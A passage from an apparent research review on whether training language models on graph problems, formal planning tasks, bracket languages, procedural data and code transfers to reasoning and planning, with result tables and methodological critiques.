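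Training the network to predict several future words at once raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60% to 85%, but slightly lowered it on the short ones. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis that predicting one word at a time can hide the need to look ahead. The measurements show only statistical dependence, so they can't establish that the network used the information about the other valid path.

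### Textbook graph problems

The networks above learned only paths. Other researchers train existing language models on standard graph problems, such as finding the shortest path, checking whether two nodes are connected, and detecting cycles. They hope the models will also improve at mathematics and logic. An early collection, GraphWiz (2024), has 17,158 worked examples of nine kinds of problem.

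*Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) introduces a much larger dataset, GraphPile, with 2.7 million examples and 10.9 billion tokens. It covers 23 kinds of problem on graphs of 6 to 40 nodes. A program solves each problem and GPT-4o rewords the solution, so the answers don't depend on whether GPT-4o can solve the problem. The dataset also includes versions of the problems with real names in place of numbers, code that solves them, and execution traces, which record what a program does at each step.

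The researchers continued the pretraining of three models on GraphPile. The table shows scores before and after.

| Test | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph problems (GraphWiz) | 34.6 → 54.8 | 4.5 → 49.9 | 1.9 → 52.2 |
| Mathematics, average of 11 tests | 39.0 → 41.8 | 48.9 → 53.8 | 52.9 → 56.6 |
| Mathematics with tables (TabMWP) | 39.6 → 42.0 | 57.9 → 50.6 | 63.6 → 59.2 |
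| Logic (RuleTaker) | 3.4 → 20.5 | 22.8 → 43.1 | 35.3 → 61.1 |
| Commonsense (StrategyQA) | 59.3 → 59.4 | 66.2 → 69.7 | 58.9 → 69.6 |
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 21.2 → 41.0 | 25.8 → 26.0 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Despite large gains on RuleTaker, five of the six scores are below the roughly 50% that guessing should achieve on its true-or-false questions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving answers in the expected form. Gemma also got worse on two other logic tests, and the researchers report declines in translation and summarisation.

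The main comparison is with the original models, which had no extra training, so it can't separate the effect of graph problems from that of 10.9 billion tokens of any careful step-by-step text. A further experiment partly controls for format by fine-tuning both versions of each model on the same practice problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With this fine-tuning, Llama 3.1's lead from GraphPile shrank from 11.6 points to 1.3, but Llama 3 kept a lead of 9.7 points and Gemma's grew to 23.6. Graph problems can therefore teach something beyond the format, but the amount varies greatly between models.

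Removing the execution traces from the collection lowered Gemma's average on logic from 9.0 to 4.8, about the same as before any training, and eliminated almost all of its gain on code. Removing the problems with real names, which made up an even larger share of the tokens, left mathematics, logic and code almost unchanged. The gains seem to come from practice at following a procedure step by step, while facts about the world contributed little. Traces of programs unrelated to graphs might work as well.

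Transfer also required a lot of data. Gemma trained on a fifth of GraphPile improved at graph problems but stayed about level with the original model on everything else. Stronger models gained less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder gained 15.8 points on graph problems, 3.6 on mathematics and 1.1 on logic.

Other projects change the training method. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on worked solutions can make a model overfit to artificial problems, and instead trains models to reach the goal of each problem. This improved results on connectivity by 25% on average, although the training data included connectivity problems. *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners* (2025) reports that a model trained to score solutions to graph problems also helped on four sets of mathematics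 problems.

GraphPile includes route-finding problems, but none of the 22 tests that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used requires a sequence of actions that changes the state of the world. Their results are therefore evidence about transfer to reasoning, but whether the same training improves planning remains untested.

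## Training on formal planning problems

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format since 1998, describes exactly how each action in a planning problem changes the world. Like a knowledge graph, a PDDL description is structured knowledge, but it records what actions do as well as which facts are true.

### How PDDL describes an action

A PDDL domain sets the rules by listing the possible actions and relations, and each problem adds a starting state and a goal. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the statements the action makes true or false.

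The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose B4 is on B2, B2 is on B3, and B1 stands alone on the table. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The accompanying table shows the action of unstacking B4 from B2.

| Part | Statements |
|---|---|
| State before | B4 is on B2; B2 is on B3; B1 and B3 are on the table; B1 and B4 are clear; the hand is empty |
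| Preconditions | B4 is on B2; B4 is clear; the hand is empty |
| Becomes true | The hand holds B4; B2 is clear |
| Becomes false | B4 is on B2; B4 is clear; the hand is empty |
| State after | The hand holds B4; B2 is on B3; B1 and B3 are on the table; B1 and B2 are clear |

If $s$ is the set of statements that hold before action $a$, the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

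where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the statements that become false and $\text{add}(a)$ those that become true. A statement such as "B4 is on B2" is a triple, so a state is much like a small knowledge graph and an action is a rule for editing it. Statements missing from a state count as false, which is the closed-world assumption.

Suppose the goal is a tower with B4 on B1, B1 on B2, and B2 on B3. After unstacking B4, the hand can put it on the table, back on B2, or on B1. All three actions are valid, but returning B4 to B2 undoes the first action, and placing it on B1 covers the block that has to move next. Planning therefore requires more than identifying valid actions.

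PDDL is convenient for training because ordinary programs can generate random problems, solve them and check a model's plans. The training plans don't have to come from a stronger language model, and a plan's score doesn't depend on the wording of the model's reasoning.

### Training on finished plans

*Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned CodeT5, a model pretrained on computer code, on four planning domains. For each domain, the researchers generated 18,000 problems, solved them with the conventional planner Fast Downward, and kept a fifth for testing. Each prompt contained the starting state, the goal, and every action's preconditions and effects. The model wrote valid plans for 97% of the test problems in Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and for 90% in Blocksworld. Most of the valid plans were also as short as possible.

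The test problems were no larger than the training problems, and the Blocksworld ones had two to five blocks. Five blocks can form only 501 arrangements, so the training plans probably passed through nearly all of them. Because the rules of Blocksworld never change, a model trained on it can succeed while ignoring the rules in the prompt. These scores therefore show that a language model can learn a small planning domain, but not that it can work from a new set of rules.

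### Training on explanations and a validator's feedback

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to check the rules explicitly. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, has two phases. In the first, a model trains on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action is or isn't allowed. The incorrect plans break a precondition, misapply an effect or miss the goal. In the second, the model writes its own plans, including the state after each action. A validation program, VAL, checks every step, and the model trains on VAL's feedback for up to 15 rounds.

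The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 100 problems from each of three domains. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but replaces the meaningful names with unrelated ones. Logistics involves moving packages by truck and airplane.

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
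| Second phase only | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both, told only whether each action is valid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both, told what is wrong with each action | 94% | 64% | 79% |

GPT-4 improved by similar amounts, to 91%, 59% and 78%. Giving the reason for an error seems to help, but with 100 problems per domain, only the 15-point difference on Mystery Blocksworld is unlikely to be due to chance.

A planner that used only the stated rules would do equally well on both versions of Blocksworld. The trained Llama model scored 30 points lower on the renamed version, so it still relied partly on familiar words or problems. But better knowledge of real blocks would not easily explain its rise from 1% to 64% on that version.

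It is less clear how well the training transfers to new domains. Verma and colleagues describe the test domains as unseen, but their main results don't compare performance on domains used in training with performance on domains left out. That comparison matters because, as they acknowledge, models fine-tuned on plans usually transfer poorly to other kinds of problem. The results also include no control for format, so some of the gain over the untrained model may come from learning how to write a plan that VAL can parse.

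### Efficient plans and random walks

A model could produce good plans by imitating common sequences of actions, without keeping track of the states between them. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, looked for signs of such tracking in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They fine-tuned copies of it on the same number of plans from three sources:

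- Efficient plans from Fast Downward, which the researchers call optimal
- Random walks, which choose any valid action at each step and treat the final state as the goal
- Random walks that never return to an earlier state

After each kind of training, the models solved nearly all new Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In a ranking test, the researchers then stopped each model partway through a plan and checked whether it gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. Finally, they gave the models problems with more blocks than any in training.

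| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Passed the ranking test | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 8 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without returns | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |

The models trained on ordinary random walks were by far the best at separating valid actions from invalid ones, but they solved no problems with six or more blocks. At least half of their plans for these larger problems contained only valid actions but still did not reach the goal. One likely reason is that random walks often double back, which gives a model little practice at working towards a distant goal.

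The models trained on efficient plans may have learned the rules despite their low ranking scores. Such a model learns to predict the next useful action, so it should give almost no probability to a valid but useless one. How it ranks options with probabilities near zero is therefore weak evidence of whether it learned the rules. Emami and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal values, and the classifiers distinguished valid from invalid actions almost perfectly after every kind of training.

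The classifiers were less successful at recovering the state itself. In models trained on random walks, the classifiers could detect whether the hand was empty but often couldn't identify which block was on which. The relation between two blocks is the part of the state that most resembles a knowledge-graph triple. The poor result may be partly because any particular pair of blocks is rarely stacked, which left few positive examples in the classifiers' training data. The experiments don't show whether the models use this internal information when they plan.

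The paper concludes that covering more of the possible states helps a model learn a domain's rules. The ranking test suggests otherwise, because walks without returns cover more states than ordinary walks but produced much lower scores. The researchers suspect the scores were lower because those walks leave out valid actions that lead back to an earlier state. On larger problems, walks without returns worked much better than ordinary walks, but efficient plans worked at least as well. Results for efficient plans varied widely between training runs, by about 27 points with six blocks.

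### Choosing valid actions in 11 domains

In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models learn which actions are valid. They generated sequences of actions in standard planning domains and trained models to list every valid action in a given state. An answer counted as correct only if it included every valid action and no invalid ones. The table shows six of the 11 domains in which they tested three larger Qwen models.

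| Domain | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisitAll | 93.5% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Blocksworld | 68.0% | 88.2% | 86.0% |
| Depots | 56.0% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Rovers | 7.8% | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| Logistics | 5.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% |
| FloorTile | 0.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. In separate training runs, the 3-billion-parameter model chose the valid Logistics action from a list of two to eight candidates about 96% of the time. A model can therefore do well on a multiple-choice test of a domain's rules even when it can't apply them to every possible action.

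The researchers also varied the training data for a smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and tested how well it predicted the state that follows an action in invented worlds. Its accuracy on questions about five types of action fell from 98.7% to 47.7% when the training data covered 20 types instead of five. The researchers suggest that rules are harder to learn alongside other rules. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so the model probably saw far fewer examples of each type.

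Training on a wider range of examples usually helped, as did mixing short and long sequences. In nine planning domains, training on sequences of two, four and six actions gave an average accuracy of 67.8%, compared with 42.9% for six-action sequences alone. These averages exclude four domains where the model almost always failed. Across all 13 domains, average accuracy was 47.4% with the mixed lengths and 30.3% with six-action sequences alone.

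None of these tests required a plan. This matters because the models that Emami and colleagues trained on random walks recognised valid actions well but couldn't reach a goal in larger problems.

### Writing out what each action will do

PDDL-Instruct had models write the state after each action but didn't measure how much this helped. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with a model trained from scratch on crafting tasks. In each task, the model gets some starting items, including useless ones, and has to make a target item by combining items in the right order.

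The underlying data resembles a small ontology in which every item belongs to a category and the recipes apply to categories. For example, the model learns that any Crystalgrain and any Glowfern make a Quartz Solution. The prompt lists a Crystal Speck as a kind of Crystalgrain but omits the recipe, so the model has to remember it. The recipes are invented, and the test tasks use new combinations of familiar items.

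One version of the model learned to name each action directly. The other learned to write out the relevant recipes, work back from the target to the available items, and then choose an action. The researchers call this method explicit world modelling, because the model writes down how actions change the state. It raised the success rate by 9.4 points on tasks of one to five steps (from 89.5% to 98.9%), by 39.3 points on tasks of six to eight steps, and by 45.8 points on longer tasks.

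This is good evidence that written reasoning helps with long plans. It doesn't show that predicting the next state is the important part, because the written reasoning also includes recalling the recipes and searching for a route to the target. Testing a version with the recall but not the search would help separate these effects.

Emami and colleagues had less success when their models wrote out the full state after each action. In Logistics, models trained on random walks went from reaching 100% of goals to 5%. The longer text was harder to learn, but extra training data brought the average for models that wrote out states back to 97%. Writing out states may therefore help only after enough training, or when the model writes only the parts it needs.

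Men and colleagues also tested whether models could learn longer tasks by training only on short ones. The table shows average success rates with all models trained for the same number of steps.

| Training tasks | 1–5 steps | 6–8 steps | 9 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Short, with 5% of the middle tasks | 92.5% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| Short and middle | 98.0% | 87.7% | 1.7% |
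| Short and middle, with half of the long tasks | 98.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |

The researchers conclude that models struggle to combine individual skills, but the short tasks took up to five steps, so the model trained only on them could already combine several recipes. It failed at plans longer than those it had practised, and a small number of longer examples helped a great deal. Training on the recipes alone, without any plans, would be closer to training on a knowledge graph, but the experiments didn't include this.

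When the training data contained eight inefficient styles of solution for every four good ones, success on middle and long tasks fell almost to zero. The inefficient solutions also left out the detailed reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether bad decisions or missing reasoning caused the drop.

### Realistic planning tasks

Many everyday plans depend more on satisfying many requirements together, such as a budget, opening hours and travel times, than on tracking physical changes. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains problems of this kind. Experts sorted real planning tasks into more than 30 types, including staff schedules, deliveries and emergency response, and listed the constraints that apply to each. Language models then combined these into new problems with a checklist for scoring answers. People reviewed the results, and in one audited batch about 14% of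 the problems needed substantial corrections.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 300 of these problems and compared it with one trained on a similar number of problems that people had written from scratch. The table gives the share of each model's plans that met every requirement on two existing travel-planning tests.

| Training | TravelPlanner | ChinaTravel |
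|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 50.9% |
| Problems written by people | 33.9% | 52.4% |
| PlanningBench problems | 46.9% | 58.4% |

Both trained models practised planning under a checklist, so that alone is unlikely to explain the advantage of the PlanningBench problems. Those problems draw on an organised set of task types and constraints, but they also have more carefully controlled difficulty and usually a single best answer, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered. PlanningBench's task types also include routes and travel, so the two tests measure transfer to new travel problems more than to an unfamiliar kind of planning.

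Some evidence suggests that it matters whether training problems have a single best answer. Training on PlanningBench problems raised the average score on three tests of following complex instructions from 38.7% to 45.8%. Training on problems generated with less emphasis on a single best answer raised it only to 39.5%. An earlier batch of about 1,000 problems with looser scoring produced no clear gains. If many mediocre plans earn a partial reward, a model can learn to satisfy individual requirements without making the whole plan work.

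PlanningBench also tested leading models on its 467 test problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, meeting 92.4% of individual requirements but producing a fully correct plan only 63.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one 53.3% of the time. Newer models have since appeared and probably do better. The scores also depend on the judgement of GPT-oss-120b, an open model much weaker than the best models it judged.

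Most failures came from wrong calculations or assignments, which accounted for 66% of GPT-5.4's errors. Another 11% came from losing track of a changing plan. Knowing more facts would probably prevent few of these errors, because each prompt already contains all the information needed.

### Plans built from a model-written ontology

An ontology can also shape the plans used for training. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in CrafText, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The system, SuperIgor, uses a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the plans and a separate, much smaller network that learns to carry them out.

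The language model first lists the subtasks needed for the game's instructions, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. For each subtask $t$, it then answers the same question many times: which other subtasks have to come first? If it names subtask $r$ in $k$ of $N$ answers, the estimated probability that $t$ requires $r$ is

$$P(r \to t) = \frac{k}{N}.$$

A program keeps the links that are frequent enough and uses them to add missing steps to each plan and put the steps in order. The researchers call the result an ontology, although it contains only prerequisites, without classes or general rules. The game-playing network starts with plans that need one skill, then moves on to longer plans when they contain at most one skill it hasn't mastered. The language model also trains on these plans and later learns to prefer the ones that worked best in the game.

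The game-playing network succeeded on single-goal tasks 35% of the time after the first round of training. It succeeded 6% of the time without the ontology, and 8% with the ontology but without the gradual progression from easy to hard plans.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ontology, because removing the ontology also removes the structured plans built from it, which the gradual progression needs. A better control would keep the subtasks and plan lengths but shuffle the prerequisites.

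Other results suggest that the quality of the plans matters. The network's success rate on the training tasks ranged from 14% to 43%, depending on which language model wrote the ontology and plans. Some models produced so many duplicate subtasks that the researchers considered the full system impractical to run. The models also differed in how well they wrote plans, so the variation can't be attributed to the links alone.

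The scores measure how well the game-playing network acts, and the researchers did not test whether the language model became better at planning in general. The ontology also came from the language model, so it supplied no outside facts. It probably helped mainly by making the model's existing knowledge consistent and usable. Playing the game directly was much harder for language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 24% of single-goal tasks and 5% of multi-goal tasks, although the researchers caution that such scores depend heavily on how the prompt describes the game.

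### No direct test of factual graphs

None of these projects trained a language model on a factual knowledge graph or ontology and then tested it on a planning benchmark. The projects that trained on real graphs, such as those covering medicine or films, tested question answering instead. Liu and colleagues suggested that OntoTune had improved a model's planning but didn't test planning directly. A direct test may exist elsewhere, but these projects provide only indirect evidence that training on factual graphs improves planning.

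The crafting experiments of Men and colleagues come closest to testing whether training on structured data improves planning, because the model had to remember a set of linked rules and use them to plan. However, the rules were invented, and the model learned them from worked plans. Syed's key-and-door experiment did compare a correct graph with a shuffled one, but it used small game-playing networks instead of language models.

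There is also reason to expect little benefit on the usual planning tests, because Blocksworld and PlanningBench problems include all the necessary facts and a model gains nothing from having memorised others. Training on a graph could still help if it gave the model general practice at linking facts, but that practice doesn't cover the preconditions or effects of actions. A factual graph seems more likely to help when a planner needs knowledge missing from the prompt, such as which tool a repair requires or which permit a builder must get first.

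In a direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on a real graph of such prerequisites, another on a shuffled version, and a third on the real graph's facts written in ordinary prose. They would then train all three on the same small set of plans and test them on new tasks that depend on facts missing from the prompt.

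## Training on formal languages and code that carry no facts

Blocksworld and the invented crafting recipes contain no facts about the real world, but they have objects, rules and goals. Some researchers go further and train models on strings of brackets, lists of random numbers, or computer code. If a model reasons better after learning to match brackets, the improvement can't come from new facts.

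The usual method is to train a new network briefly on such sequences, then on ordinary text. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, name the first stage after the simple procedures that generate its data. Cheng and colleagues used the same order with symbolic deductions, which are much more complex than these sequences.

### What predicting brackets requires

In the sequence ( [ { } ] ), every bracket closes, and the one that opened last closes first. A program generates such sequences by randomly choosing at each step whether to open or close a bracket. A model can't predict that choice, but it can learn which closing bracket the rules allow.

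| Sequence so far | Only closing bracket allowed |
|---|---|
| ( [ | ] |
| ( [ { | } |
| ( [ { } | ] |
| ( [ { } ] | ) |

In the third row, the model has to skip the completed pair and find the square bracket before it. Jiang and colleagues used sequences of 128 brackets, so the matching bracket can be many positions back.

With only one type of bracket, counting is enough. The depth at position $i$ is

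$$\text{depth}(i) = \text{brackets opened up to } i - \text{brackets closed up to } i,$$

and a sequence is valid if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. With several types of nested brackets, the model also has to know which type opened last. A looser version lets brackets cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. A model can handle this version by keeping a separate count for each type, without finding any particular earlier bracket.

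### From 11% to 98% on a recall test

Jiang and colleagues trained tiny two-layer networks on one kind of sequence, then on a simple task. In the recall task, the network reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, then is given one of the markers again and has to output its value. The table shows accuracy on this task and three others, averaged over ten runs. In reversed addition, the digits of each number appear in reverse order.

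| First stage | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3% | 52.7% | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 96.9% | 87.8% | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| Crossing brackets, 16 types | 18.6% | 70.8% | 87.0% | 71.1% |
| Removing duplicates from a list | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Best first stage for each task, with its sequences shuffled | 10.3% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 69.9% |

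Training on nested brackets greatly improved recall, but training on crossing brackets had little effect, possibly because a network can predict crossing brackets by counting, without learning to find a particular earlier symbol. The benefits were also narrow, and training on four types of nested bracket made the networks worse at reversed addition and sorting.

For the last row, the researchers put the symbols of each sequence in random order. The networks trained on the same symbols but without the rule that connected them, and the gains disappeared. This is stronger evidence for the effect of structure than most of the graph projects provide, because few of them tested a shuffled graph.

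Each prompt in the recall task has only 61 symbols, so the task is easier than the term "long context" suggests. Jiang and colleagues kept the networks small so that they wouldn't all succeed. The result shows that training on brackets can help a weak network learn to look things up, but it doesn't show that large models lack this skill.

### Savings on text, code and mathematics

The researchers then trained networks with 124 million parameters in two stages. The networks first practised sorting, merging or removing duplicates from lists of random symbols, then trained on web text, code with comments, or mathematics problems. After 2.1 million tokens of list practice, a network needed 55% as much web text, or 67% as much code, to predict new text as well as a network that skipped the first stage. On web text, each token of list practice therefore replaced about 140 tokens. For mathematics,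 a network given 10.4 million tokens of practice needed 86% as much data.

The first stage also helped larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. These models needed 66% of the web text or 75% of the code to match the baseline, a smaller saving than at 124 million parameters.

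Better text prediction does not by itself show better reasoning, and the gains on other tests were small. The score on ARC-Easy, which asks school science questions, rose from 37.3% to 38.2%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the score rose from 27.6% to 28.3%, where guessing gives 25%. A small code model trained with the first stage solved a few programming problems, while the same model without it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

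### Where the benefit sits in the network

The two main parts of each layer in these networks are the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Jiang and colleagues tested which part accounts for the benefit by keeping one after the first stage and resetting the other to random values. The table shows the results for recall.

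| First stage | Keep the whole network | Keep attention only | Keep feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Copying a list | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reversing a list | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |

After training on copying, the attention part contained everything needed for recall, but the feed-forward part interfered with it. The paper reports that attention most consistently carries useful information. Its best-known result is an exception, since the benefit of training on four types of brackets disappeared when the researchers kept only the attention part or only the feed-forward part.

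Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported many of these experiments earlier, in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. They also combined the attention part of a network trained to remove duplicates with the feed-forward part of one trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change step by step according to their neighbours. The combined network averaged 89.3% over recall, sorting and the two kinds of addition, compared with 57.4% for a network without a first stage.

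They also tested whether the first stage merely gives the parameters a better range of sizes. They shuffled each layer's parameters, which keeps their sizes but destroys any pattern. This removed most of the benefit for recall and addition, but only part of it for sorting and language modelling. Some of the gain on language may therefore come from better starting values rather than the structure of the data.

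### Which formal languages help with English

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as all valid bracket sequences. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) proposed that training on a formal language prepares a model for English if the language contains dependencies like those in English grammar, where a verb may have to agree with a noun many words earlier. A transformer, the standard design for language models, should also be able to learn the language's rules in a way that works for strings longer than those it trained on.

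The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on one of four formal languages, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets, which have both properties, helped most. Nested brackets of many types were next best, although the researchers say these lack the second property. Training on repeated strings, which have neither property, or on random strings made the model worse at predicting English.

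The results only partly support the theory. Brackets of a single type have both properties, yet they helped less than nested brackets of many types. Their small vocabulary may be the reason, since Jiang and colleagues found that training with very few symbols transferred poorly. Nesting can't be necessary, because the list tasks that worked best for Jiang and colleagues involve none. Crossing brackets helped most with English but did little for recall in the tiny networks, so the skill that makes brackets useful for English may not be the one that the recall task measures.

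Hu and colleagues have better evidence that the bracket-matching rule itself matters. They generated imitation sequences that ignored the rule but kept the real frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples. Training on any of these imitations helped less than training on the real sequences, though closer imitations helped more than looser ones. Too much bracket training also reduced the benefit.

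To see whether models reuse what they learn from brackets, the researchers identified the half of the attention units that mattered most for brackets, then switched off the other half after the model had trained on English. The model predicted English much better with the bracket half than with randomly chosen halves. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the bracket stage reduced the total number of tokens needed by 33%, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion.

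### Learning a new rule from each sequence

Bracket and list tasks use the same rule throughout training, but in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) change the rule with every sequence. Their program fills a 12 by 12 grid with random values and generates a small random network that determines how each cell changes. The model sees a series of grids and has to infer the rule from the earlier ones to predict the next.

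They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of such grids before training them on text. This worked better than starting with nested brackets or the same amount of web text, and even better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text. They then trained the largest model on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. Its perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a model trained without the grids, and it reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. The benefit therefore lasts beyond the first few billion tokens of text, although leading models are trained on trillions.

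The effects on reasoning were uneven. The share of GSM8K school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Its score with four attempts on BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of tasks, rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, compared with 29.7% for a model that started with web text. There was no statistically reliable gain on the programming test HumanEval.

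Lee and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from the attention weights, and that keeping the feed-forward weights made the model worse at web text. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that keeping only the feed-forward weights worked best for web text. The two projects used different first stages of training, so which weights help probably depends on what the model was trained on first.

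### Two ways of adding code

Code is the most common structured data in real training sets, and it makes up about 10% to 30% of the text used for general models. Whether it helps with anything besides programming is hard to tell, because adding code usually changes the amount of other text too. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore mixed code and English in two ways. In the competitive setting, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so every token of code replaced one of English. In the additive setting, the English stayed at 132 billion tokens and the code came on top. If $m$ is the share of code, the additive total is

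$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{English}}}{1-m}.$$

At 50% code, this gives a total of 264 billion tokens. The researchers also trained models on English alone, using the same total token counts, to separate the effect of code from that of extra training. All the models had about 374 million parameters.

More code helped models translate English sentences into logical formulas, especially sentences with familiar phrases in new positions. Code barely changed how often the formulas had matching parentheses, so better punctuation can't fully explain the improvement. Multi-digit arithmetic also improved, but in the competitive setting the gain peaked at 40% to 50% code.

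In both settings, the models also became less accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of related words, and working out what an indirect reply implies. They did worse on general knowledge too, such as how many legs a horse has. The losses in the additive setting are harder to explain, because those models trained on just as much English as the model without code.

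Petty and colleagues' statistics only weakly support their conclusion that code helps on balance across BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, code made the largest gains bigger and widened the spread of results, but the change in the average could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

### Separating code from the text around it

Real code comes with comments, and many web pages mix code with explanations. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, separated standalone programs from such mixtures in a collection of 10 trillion tokens. They trained one model on the full collection and another without the standalone programs, replacing them with more of the other data. Both models were trained on the mixtures of code and text.

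They also used a simple classifier, trained to tell code from other text, to pick out mathematical texts that are laid out like code, with explicit steps and symbols. These texts replaced some of the other mathematical data, so the total amount of mathematics stayed the same. The table shows how each change affected the score.

| Mathematics test | Including standalone code | Using more structured mathematics |
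|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |

Standalone code improved programming but lowered scores on hard mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with gains that came from the explanations mixed in with it. However, the model trained without code also saw more mathematics, which replaced part of the code. The lower scores therefore show that code helped mathematics less than the data that replaced it, not that code damages mathematical ability.

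The second column avoids that problem, but the selected texts differed in more than layout. They were about five times as long as typical problems from the MATH collection, and their solutions had more steps. Longer, more complete solutions might have helped just as much in ordinary prose.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the form of code more directly. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming answers and on altered versions of them. Across 3,331 experiments, damaging the structure of the code hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, particularly on mathematics and code. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and code with misleading comments remained competitive. Models thus seem to benefit from seeing an orderly procedure, which other formats can also provide. This is consistent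 with the experiments on graph problems, where step-by-step execution traces mattered more than real names.

Training on code can weaken a model's everyday physical knowledge. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that as the share of code rose, models with 1 billion parameters did worse on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test about using physical objects, but slightly better on social questions. According to the paper, results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Zhao and colleagues also found small losses on HellaSwag and PIQA.

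Choosing good synthetic tasks is also difficult. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), only 30% of the training data varied between models. Direct practice clearly improved performance on only 14 of the 27 tasks tested, and the kinds of task that models learned most easily did not always help most with code.

### From text to tables

In *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, Fadlon and Bar (2026) tested whether, conversely, training on text helps with structured data. They fine-tuned two models with about 1 billion parameters on five tables, turning each row into a sentence. For example, a model had to predict heart disease from a patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements. They then repeated the training after replacing the values in all the layers with random numbers, which erased most of what the models had learned from text.

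When trained on all the rows, the erased models did about as well as the intact ones on tables but much worse on three text tasks. Keeping only the first layer was usually enough for the tables. Text pretraining helped mainly when there were few examples, and the gains were clearest at 128 to 512 rows.

These results don't show that a model can use a table without any language, because the erased models kept their word vectors and so still had some information about what "blood pressure" means. The tasks were also simple classifications in which each row stands alone, and one was so easy that a fine-tuned model got a perfect score. Answering a question from a knowledge graph requires connecting several entries, which these tests didn't require.

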